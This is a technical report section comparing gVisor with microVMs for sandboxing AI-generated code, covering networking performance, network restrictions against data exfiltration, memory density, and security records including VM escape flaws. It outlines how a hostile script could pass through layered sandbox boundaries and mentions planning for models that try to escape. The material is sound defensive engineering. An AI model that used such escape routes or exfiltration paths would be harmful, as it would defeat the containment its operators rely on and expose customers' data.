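According to gVisor's production guide, gVisor usually slows networking more than anything else except file access. The spreadsheet job doesn't need a network, so this only affects scripts that install packages, load data from remote storage or query a database. Even then, the added delay is often hard to notice because the remote service is slower.

### From a Python socket to the network card

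Suppose a script downloads a table from object storage, a cloud service that stores files and delivers them over the web. With gVisor's default settings, the download takes this course:

1. The script asks for a socket and connects it to the store's address. The platform catches both calls, and the Sentry creates the socket as a data structure in its own memory.
2. Netstack, the Sentry's TCP/IP code, builds the packet that opens the connection, including the container's own network address.
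3. The packet joins a queue. A goroutine takes packets from the queue in batches and writes them to a packet socket on the host. The host kernel first handles the data here.
4. The host kernel sends the packet through the virtual network device that Docker or Kubernetes has set up, as it would for any container.
5. Replies arrive through the same packet socket. Netstack puts them in order, acknowledges them and stores the data in the socket's buffer.
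6. The script's next read copies the data out of that buffer.

gVisor's *Networking Guide* describes this route. The Sentry can't open host sockets, so it starts with the packet socket already open. When the sandbox starts, gVisor also copies the addresses and routes of the virtual device into netstack, so the script sees the network settings it would see in an ordinary container.

Connections between programs in the same sandbox never leave the Sentry. A Jupyter notebook and its Python process can therefore exchange messages without using the host's network code.

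According to Gudger's *gVisor Networking Security* (2020), netstack needs no more than three host calls to read and write packets. On current Linux kernels, the Sentry can also make those calls less often by handing the host one large packet to split. gVisor's manual page *Networking* warns that turning this feature off greatly slows large transfers.

### Why gVisor doesn't use Linux's network code

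In 2020, Linux's network code had about 1.1 million lines, several times as many as all of gVisor. It offered more than 150 options for the most common kinds of socket, and a program in an ordinary container can try them in any combination. Netstack, gVisor's network stack, supported 34. Under gVisor, the host kernel receives only finished packets.

Gudger argued that the host's packet code should be relatively robust because packets usually come from the internet and the code has been heavily scrutinized. The raw-packet flaw described earlier (CVE-2020-14386), which that scrutiny had missed, came to light five months later.

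Host networking is faster than netstack, but besides adding the exposure described earlier, it sends even connections between programs in the same sandbox through the host kernel. It also supported fewer features than netstack when Gudger wrote, because some features need host calls that the developers consider unsafe. A program that fails with netstack may therefore fail with host networking too.

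The production guide suggests host networking for "semi-trusted" programs that depend on network speed. gVisor's developers also state that the guide is not meant for running untrusted code, so the suggestion does not apply to code interpreters.

gVisor can also load a network stack from another developer. gVisor's *package plugin* includes extra filter rules for this option, which the Sentry needs when Go code calls C code. The operator then gives up some of the protection that comes from writing the Sentry in Go.

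### Throughput and concurrency

In April 2020, Gudger reported download speeds of about 17 gigabits per second with gVisor and 42 with plain Linux, and upload speeds of 8 and 43. The measurements came from iperf3, a program that sends data as fast as it can. Gudger didn't say which machine the tests ran on.

Much of the lost speed came from Go's memory management. Netstack created a new buffer for nearly every packet and left it for the garbage collector to clean up, which took 20 to 30 percent of netstack's processing time. *How we Eliminated 99% of gVisor Networking Memory Allocations* (Manning, 2022) explains how gVisor's developers changed netstack to reuse buffers from a pool. Throughput rose by more than 30 percent, and the change became the default in October 2022.

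The change also made netstack harder to maintain. Developers now have to track what is using each buffer and release it themselves. Mistakes in this kind of manual tracking caused several of gVisor's CVEs. New netstack tests must check for buffers that the code never releases.

Moebius, Pfandzelter and Bermbach (2024), in *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?*, compared gVisor with ordinary containers, Firecracker microVMs and two unikernels, which combine a program with a minimal operating system. They ran the tests on a small Intel computer with Ubuntu 23.04. gVisor used the KVM platform, and every sandbox had one processor and 512 mebibytes of memory. The client and sandbox ran on the same computer, so no physical network slowed the transfers.

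For the throughput test, a small web server in the sandbox repeatedly sent a 50-mebibyte file to four clients until they had received 10 gibibytes in total. gVisor reached about 180 mebibytes per second, the lowest rate of the five systems tested. The next slowest, the unikernel Nanos, reached 271.

The concurrency test sent 32,768 requests to a server that did no work, with between 1 and 4,096 arriving at once. gVisor was by far the slowest and could not handle more than 512 at once. Nanos had errors above 256, while the microVM answered up to 24,621 requests per second.

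These results are now old, and they describe a web server limited to a single processor, which the script's code, netstack and the Go runtime all shared. The 180 mebibytes per second equal about 1.5 gigabits, less than a tenth of Gudger's download figure, so the available processor time evidently matters a great deal. Moebius and colleagues attribute the poor results to netstack but don't isolate the cause of the failure above 512 requests. Code interpreters rarely serve hundreds of clients at once, so the throughput figure is more relevant to them than that failure.

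Moebius and colleagues probably tested a release that included the pooled buffers, given their version of Ubuntu. The company Coder, which uses netstack as a library in its remote-development software, contributed another improvement in spring 2024.

### Distant servers

A TCP sender keeps a copy of all data that the receiver has not yet acknowledged. The receiver announces its window, which is the amount of data it has room for, and the sender must not have more than that in transit. The highest possible speed is therefore roughly the window divided by the round-trip time.

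Curtis (2024), in *How We Improved the Performance of a Userspace TCP Stack in Go*, found that Coder's software had a TCP window of about 512 kilobytes, half of netstack's default receive buffer. This window permits about 520 megabytes per second at a round trip of 1 millisecond, but less than 9 megabytes per second at 60 milliseconds, which is typical between the east and west coasts of the United States. Coder enlarged its buffers. runsc may set its own buffer sizes differently, so the same limit may not apply to it.

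Curtis also noticed that transfers stalled after a second or two. A new TCP connection keeps doubling its speed until packets are lost, and on a long route it can overshoot badly. Linux detects small increases in delay and slows the connection before packets are lost. Netstack lacked this method, called HyStart, until Coder contributed it.

According to Curtis, nobody had noticed the problem because Google runs gVisor inside data centres, where round trips are short. This is consistent with the advantage of Cloud Run's microVMs on connections that lose packets. Google tuned netstack for traffic within a data centre, so the tuning suits a code interpreter that loads data from the same data centre, but not one that downloads from distant websites.

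### Installing packages and querying databases

*Caging the Agents* reports that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a TCP connection in a company's 2026 deployment, but doesn't explain how the company measured this. If the figure is right, gVisor adds 0.4 to 1 second to a script that opens a new connection for each of 200 database queries. Reusing one connection for all of them reduces the added connection time to at most 5 milliseconds.

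The slowdown also depends on how much work each query does. gVisor's old Performance Guide shows large slowdowns for small requests to the database Redis and smaller slowdowns for requests that make Redis do more work. The measurements are out of date, but the pattern should persist because every request still requires system calls. A script should therefore lose less time to gVisor if it fetches a table in one query instead of row by row.

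Installing packages takes longer than either. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,535 data-science scripts in gVisor, each in a new sandbox with 8 processor cores and 8 GB of memory, and measured the time until each script had loaded its packages.

| How the sandbox got its packages | Total for 1,535 scripts | Average per script |
|---|---|---|
| Installed with pip for each script | 7.31 hours | 17.1 s |
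| Already in a large shared image | 2.07 hours | 4.9 s |
| Mostly restored from one of 33 saved sandboxes | 0.33 hours | 0.8 s |

The researchers did not repeat the test on plain Linux, so we can't tell how much of the 17 seconds is gVisor's overhead and how much is the normal time to download, unpack and import the packages. But the table shows that a provider can save about 12 seconds per script by putting common packages in the image instead of installing them during a session. That is probably far more than any change to netstack could save.

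### A worked example

The time for a large download depends on the slowest part of the route:

download time = time to connect + size of the file ÷ slowest rate on the route

If the 1-gigabyte Parquet file from the last section is in object storage instead, its download time depends on the network rate. In Gudger's test, plain Linux received 42 gigabits per second and gVisor received 17. Moebius and colleagues measured 180 mebibytes per second for gVisor with one processor, but they measured sending, so their figure is only a rough guide to downloads.

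| Slowest part outside the sandbox | Plain Linux | gVisor, 2020 download rate | gVisor, 2024 one-processor rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 5.3 s |
| Network of 10 gigabits per second | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 5.3 s |
| Store that delivers 100 megabytes per second | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |

The last row uses the rate that Sivaraman and colleagues assumed for object storage. At that rate gVisor adds no noticeable delay, because even the slow version of netstack can receive data faster than the store sends it. Connecting adds a few hundredths of a second at most. gVisor limits the download speed when the store is fast and the sandbox has little processor time. This happens in the middle row, where the download takes more than six times as long as on plain Linux.

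If the slow store is far away, the connection can become the limit instead of the store. With a 20-millisecond round trip and the window Curtis observed, one connection could carry only about 26 megabytes per second, and the download would take 38 seconds. Four connections, each fetching a different part of the file, could together carry about 105 megabytes per second and make the store the limit again. A provider should therefore compare a download over one connection with the same download over several before buying faster machines.

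The provider can also download the file outside the sandbox and share it through a bind mount. The download then runs at the host's normal speed, and the script can't access the keys to the store.

### When to switch the network off

A code interpreter should have no outside network if its image contains the usual packages and the provider supplies the user's files. gVisor's `--network=none` setting removes outside access but keeps connections inside the sandbox working. The Sentry then doesn't need its packet socket, so an attacker who took over the Sentry would have one fewer link to the host.

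The main reason to block network access is to keep a script from sending the user's data to a third party, which gVisor's kernel design does not prevent. Pei and Block wrote that, by default, Cloud Run's sandboxes for AI-written code block a script's request to send data to a malicious server. Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run* shows that a developer has to explicitly allow outbound traffic when starting a sandbox.

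Some jobs need a network connection only part of the time. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Vercel, which rents out sandboxes, recommends installing packages during a trusted set-up phase and cutting off the package server before any generated code runs. In another example, Vercel loads the data first, blocks access to storage while the agent works, and then restores it to save the results.

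This works less well if the model decides which packages it needs as it goes. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions and found that 31 percent imported new packages after the first step. A large image covers many of these cases. For the others, a provider can keep a package proxy available, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT.

Scripts that query a live database need an open route to it. The operator can list the permitted destinations in Kubernetes, although *Caging the Agents* warns that the addresses behind a domain name often change. gVisor also has an experimental setting that sends the sandbox's packets to a proxy the operator chooses. The proxy has to do the filtering, and traffic through any second network interface in the sandbox bypasses the proxy.

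A script can still send data out through a permitted destination, as the failure of Anthropic's proxy in Claude Cowork showed. If a rule permits a whole storage service, a script could write to a stranger's folder there, so the rule should permit only the customer's own folder.

gVisor can limit a sandbox's outgoing traffic too, but not its incoming traffic. A limit of 100 megabits per second stops one script from flooding the network. It does little against theft, since a 10-kilobyte spreadsheet would still get out in less than a millisecond.

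## How does gVisor compare with a virtual machine for this work?

The main alternative to gVisor for a code interpreter is a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own guest kernel and few simulated devices. According to *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, E2B and Vercel rent out sandboxes built on Amazon's Firecracker. Vercel calls the microVM the standard way to run untrusted agent code.

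Code sessions tend to be short and arrive in bursts, with long waits in between. Google estimates that an agent can spend 90 to 95 percent of an interactive session waiting for a model, an outside service or a person. For such sessions, start-up time and memory use often matter more than how fast a program runs.

### Start-up time

Google Cloud offers both kinds of sandbox in its Kubernetes service and compares them in its manual. In Kubernetes, a Pod is a group of one or more containers that run together.

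| | gVisor | MicroVM (Kata Containers with Cloud Hypervisor) |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | Under 200 ms | About 1 to 2 s |
| Overhead per Pod | Varies, with low base memory | 130 MiB and a quarter of a processor |
| Machines | Most types, including ARM | Only types with nested virtualisation |
| GPUs | Some NVIDIA models | None |
| Kernel features | Some of Linux's system calls | All of Linux |

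Other microVMs start much faster. *Firecracker*, a 2020 paper by the developers of the program of the same name, reports less than 125 milliseconds from boot to application code and less than 5 megabytes of overhead, with a minimal guest kernel. These are the developers' best-case figures for their own product. Still, gVisor's lead in the table is only over Google's microVMs, which use different software and run inside another virtual machine.

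A sandbox may also boot long before it is ready to use. Adwankar's *The box an agent runs in* reports that a Claude Code microVM took about 430 milliseconds until the first process started, and 6.4 seconds until the assistant's own program was running. In Modal's PyTorch example, which used gVisor, loading the program also took most of the time. In both cases, a provider saves more time by restoring a saved session than by changing the type of sandbox.

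*Sandlock* (2026) points out that the overhead of setting up a container or microVM can be disproportionate for a very short job, such as a 50-millisecond Python run. Sandlock instead restricts an ordinary process with Linux's built-in features, so the script still runs on the host kernel. To avoid the start-up delay while keeping a separate kernel, a provider has to start sandboxes before requests arrive.

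### 100,000 sandboxes in 17.3 seconds

*gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE* (Kim and Moritz, August 2026) reports starting 100,000 gVisor sandboxes in 17.3 seconds. Ray is a system for spreading Python work over many machines. Kim works at Google and Moritz at Anyscale, which develops Ray. *Announcing Native Sandboxing in Ray* (Moritz, Kim and Zhang, 2026), published the same day, gives the time as 20 seconds.

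Ray started about 5,800 sandboxes per second in total, but spread them over "thousands of nodes". With 2,000 machines, each would have started about three per second. The Firecracker paper reports up to 150 microVMs per second on a single host. The Ray test shows that Ray can place sandboxes quickly on a very large cluster, but it is not evidence that gVisor starts faster than a microVM.

The measured time also excludes some of the work. According to Ray's manual *Deploy Ray sandboxes with KubeRay*, Ray starts gVisor inside Pods that are already running, which avoids several seconds of Pod start-up. The machines were presumably already running too. Neither announcement breaks the time down or gives the number of failed starts, and neither includes a test of microVMs under the same conditions.

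Moritz and colleagues also ran coding tasks on one 14-processor virtual machine, where a single task took 29 seconds. Memory usually limited how many tasks a machine could handle. The library is experimental, and they plan to write recommended settings for models that try to escape.

### Memory and idle sessions

In *Do more with less*, Williams and Linde (2026) measured how many OpenClaw agents fit on one Google Cloud machine with 48 virtual processors before health checks began to fail. OpenClaw is an open-source agent program.

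| Set-up | Agents on one machine |
|---|---|
| MicroVMs | 61 |
| gVisor | 88 |
| gVisor, with sandboxes kept ready for bursts | 133 |
| gVisor, with idle agents suspended | 274 |

Only the first two rows compare the sandboxes. The 44 percent gain is useful, but the processor reservation may explain nearly all of it. The machine had 0.79 processors for each agent in a microVM and 0.55 for each agent in gVisor. The difference, 0.24, almost exactly matches the quarter of a processor in Google's overhead figure. Memory overhead for all 61 microVMs totals only about 8 of the machine's 192 gigabytes. The processor match could be a coincidence, since Williams and Linde don't report which resource ran out first. If it isn't, microVMs with a smaller reservation would close much of the gap.

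gVisor does have an advantage when a program frees memory. If Python deletes a large table and gives up the space, the Sentry can release that part of its memory file, and the host can use it for another sandbox. In a virtual machine, the space goes back to the guest kernel, and the host still counts it as used. Getting it back requires an extra device, called a balloon, through which the guest returns pages to the host. Perot and Chen write that gVisor allows a density that "VM-based runtimes cannot match", which is a stronger claim than a gain of 44 percent supports.

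Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine can release memory that an idle Python process still holds. To free that memory, the provider has to save the session to disk and stop it. In Google's test, suspending agents raised the number gVisor could host from 88 to 274, a much larger gain than switching from microVMs to gVisor.

MicroVMs can do this too. Google's Agent Substrate, for example, resumes a session in under 500 milliseconds. Unikraft, which sells microVM technology, claims in *Cramming 1M (Scaled to Zero) Virtual Machines in a Single Box* to fit a million suspended virtual machines on one server.

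Suppose 1,000 users have sessions open, each session's Python process holds 300 megabytes, and 5 percent of sessions are active at any moment. These figures leave out the Sentry's own memory.

| | All sessions kept in memory | Idle sessions suspended |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 300 GB | 15 GB |
| MicroVM with Google's overhead | 436 GB | 22 GB |
| MicroVM with Firecracker's overhead | 305 GB | 15 GB |

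Without suspension, the choice of microVM software matters as much as the choice between gVisor and a microVM. Suspension makes both choices matter less, because the options then differ by at most 7 gigabytes.

### Hardware, compatibility and speed

A microVM needs either nested virtualisation, which is slower, or a whole physical server, as Vercel uses at Amazon. gVisor on systrap needs neither, so it can run on any cheap, ordinary server.

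A microVM runs a real Linux kernel. Docker, eBPF and unusual file systems work if the guest kernel includes them, and programs never fail because a system call hasn't been reimplemented. Google Cloud recommends microVMs for software that expects a full Linux kernel or makes many small, quick system calls.

MicroVMs are faster for the second group because the guest kernel answers most system calls without involving the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 16,700 host system calls from Firecracker and 1.3 million from gVisor while Python loaded pandas and NumPy a hundred times. They warn against using these totals to measure security, because each design handles the script's system calls in a different place.

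gVisor may still finish a short job first, because by Google's figures it starts 0.8 to 1.8 seconds sooner than a microVM. At the 6 microseconds per host call used in the earlier examples, a job would have to make 130,000 to 300,000 calls to use up that head start. The pandas import in those examples makes 10,000. gVisor has no head start over a microVM that boots in 125 milliseconds.

### The claim of equal security

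Perot and Chen describe gVisor's security as "empirically-equivalent" to that of virtual machines. Their evidence is gVisor's list of high-impact flaws.

In most entries on the list, a script in an ordinary container exploits a Linux flaw and takes over the kernel of the virtual machine around it. gVisor stops the attack before it reaches that kernel. If each customer had a separate virtual machine, the attack would succeed, but the attacker would control a kernel that nobody else uses. Other customers are safe either way, so the claim of equal security is well supported for this class of flaw.

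The list can't support the claim in general, because it leaves out gVisor's own flaws and only one entry, the KVM flaw Januscape, involves an escape from a virtual machine to its host.

Supporters of microVMs point to their design. *SideKernel* argues that the host's kernel is out of reach because the untrusted program interacts only with a stripped-down guest kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system for running agents, uses Firecracker because its developers consider hardware virtualisation with few devices the strongest isolation that starts fast enough to give each job its own machine. They also value being able to choose which communication channels the guest gets.

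The processor enforces the boundary around a virtual machine's memory, while gVisor on systrap relies on the host kernel to trap each system call and confine the Sentry. But a virtual machine also relies on host software. KVM, which is part of the host kernel, sets up the hardware boundary, and other host programs supply the guest's disks, files and network. *SideKernel* adds that security also depends on how well developers implement a design.

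The second argument for virtual machines is that outsiders have scrutinized them for longer, though mostly in older software. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found published studies that test KVM and QEMU, a much larger program for running virtual machines, but none on Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor. They found no fuzzer in Firecracker's public code, though Amazon probably tests it privately. No microVM in their study had a public fuzzer that ran continuously, whereas gVisor is fuzzed continuously and the results are public.

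### Virtual machines also had escapes in 2026

The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw in the host's network code that let a researcher read host memory from Vercel's live Firecracker sandboxes and, in a laboratory copy, take control of the host. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* describes a memory error in the KVM module, known as Januscape, that an attacker with privileged access inside a virtual machine might use to escape. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) covers a flaw in a Kata Containers file-sharing helper that let an administrator inside the guest become an administrator of the host. Version 3.31.0 fixed it.

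Only the KVM flaw was in the virtualisation code. The other two were in host software that serves the guest, and the gVisor flaw that gave attackers root through the Gofer in September was of the same kind. Whichever sandbox a provider chooses, the programs that give it access to files and the network need as much attention as the boundary.

In a microVM, a user with root access controls the guest kernel and can send the host unusual packets or device requests without exploiting anything first. A script in gVisor normally can't, because gVisor's netstack builds the script's packets. The script would probably have had to take over the Sentry before using the October network flaw. This is an inference from gVisor's design, not the result of testing that flaw.

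Paulos Yibelo, who found the October flaw in a paid challenge, told The Hacker News that an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the main reasoning engine. If models make such flaws easier to find, years of human review are weaker evidence that few remain.

### Why counting CVEs doesn't settle it

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the CVEs of several sandboxes for the two years to May 2026. libkrun is a library for building microVMs.

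| Software | CVEs | Of these, possible or confirmed escapes |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 |

In May, gVisor looked better than Firecracker on escapes, but by October it had an escape too. The counts are so small that a single discovery can reverse the ranking.

The counts also cover different amounts of code. Firecracker has about 85,000 lines because it relies on KVM and the host kernel for much of the work. gVisor contains its own network stack, memory manager and file systems, so a mistake in any of them is included in gVisor's count. The October network flaw and Januscape are included in Linux's count, even though both could let an attacker out of a virtual machine.

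Developers and outsiders also look for flaws much harder in some programs than in others, and a widely used sandbox attracts more attackers and researchers than an obscure one. libkrun's count of zero doesn't show that it is safe, since Andronchik and Lokhmakov found neither a public fuzzer for it nor an academic study of it. Exposure also depends on how a sandbox is deployed. The Kata flaw, for example, affected only deployments that shared files in one particular way.

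The projects also have different rules for reporting vulnerabilities. gVisor usually doesn't assign a CVE to an exploit that gets no further than the Sentry, and its CVEs tend to appear months after the fixes. Firecracker publishes the CVE and the fix on the same day.

It is more useful for an operator to check the age of the version in use. In May 2026, the default settings for running E2B's software on one's own servers had specified the same Firecracker build for 399 days, and that build lacked the fix for one of the two escape flaws. Arrakis, another sandbox product, had kept the same Cloud Hypervisor version for 471 days. gVisor had no such delay in the study because the researchers installed it directly from the project. A company that builds gVisor into its own product can fall behind in the same way.

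### gVisor inside a virtual machine

A provider can also give each customer a virtual machine and run the customer's scripts in gVisor inside it. To reach another customer, a hostile script would then need to get through several layers:

1. It takes over the Sentry.
2. It exploits the virtual machine's Linux kernel through the few system calls the Sentry may make.
3. It exploits KVM, the program that runs the virtual machine, or another service on the host.

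gVisor no longer has to be perfect, because an attacker who defeats it gains a machine with only one customer's data. The Gofer flaw would have made the attacker root in that machine and not on the shared host. The outer boundary is also harder to attack. Januscape and the Kata flaw both require privileged access in the guest, and root inside gVisor is only an entry in the Sentry's records.

The layers are not fully independent, since the guest and the host both run Linux. The same flaw may exist in both kernels, especially if the provider updates them together. A gap in the network rules can also let an attacker bypass all three layers.

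A virtual machine protects customers from one another only if each customer has a separate one. Many gVisor deployments, including ordinary use of Google's Kubernetes service, put several sandboxes in one virtual machine. There, gVisor is the only barrier between the sandboxes, and the virtual machine protects the provider's other servers. The June observation of ChatGPT's container does not show which arrangement OpenAI uses.

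Using both also combines their drawbacks. By Google's figures, a customer's first job would wait one to two seconds for the virtual machine and up to 0.2 seconds for gVisor. Each customer would use 130 MiB of memory and a quarter of a processor before the Sentry starts. Scripts would still be subject to gVisor's slower system calls and compatibility gaps, and the provider would have to keep two products up to date.

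Later jobs from the same customer can reuse the virtual machine and wait only for gVisor to start. The provider can also boot machines in advance, but 100 empty ones would reserve nearly 14 gigabytes of memory and 25 processors at Google's rates. Leaner microVM software would reduce that considerably.

### When each choice is reasonable

gVisor alone is a reasonable choice for short Python jobs on rented virtual machines, provided that the provider builds the image, gives each customer a separate sandbox, restricts the network and installs new releases promptly. The case is strongest where nested virtualisation is unavailable or the jobs need a GPU on Google's service, although GPU access weakens the isolation.

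A microVM alone is the better choice if agents need a complete Linux machine, for example to run Docker, trace programs with eBPF or build large projects for hours. It also makes sense for a company that already has physical servers, or whose auditors require hardware virtualisation. That company has to watch for flaws in KVM and the host's network code as well as in the microVM software.

Using both gVisor and a virtual machine is worth the extra overhead when a sandbox escape would expose medical or financial records, or when anonymous users can keep sessions open long enough to try many attacks. Each virtual machine should then serve only one customer, and the provider should delete it when that customer's session ends.
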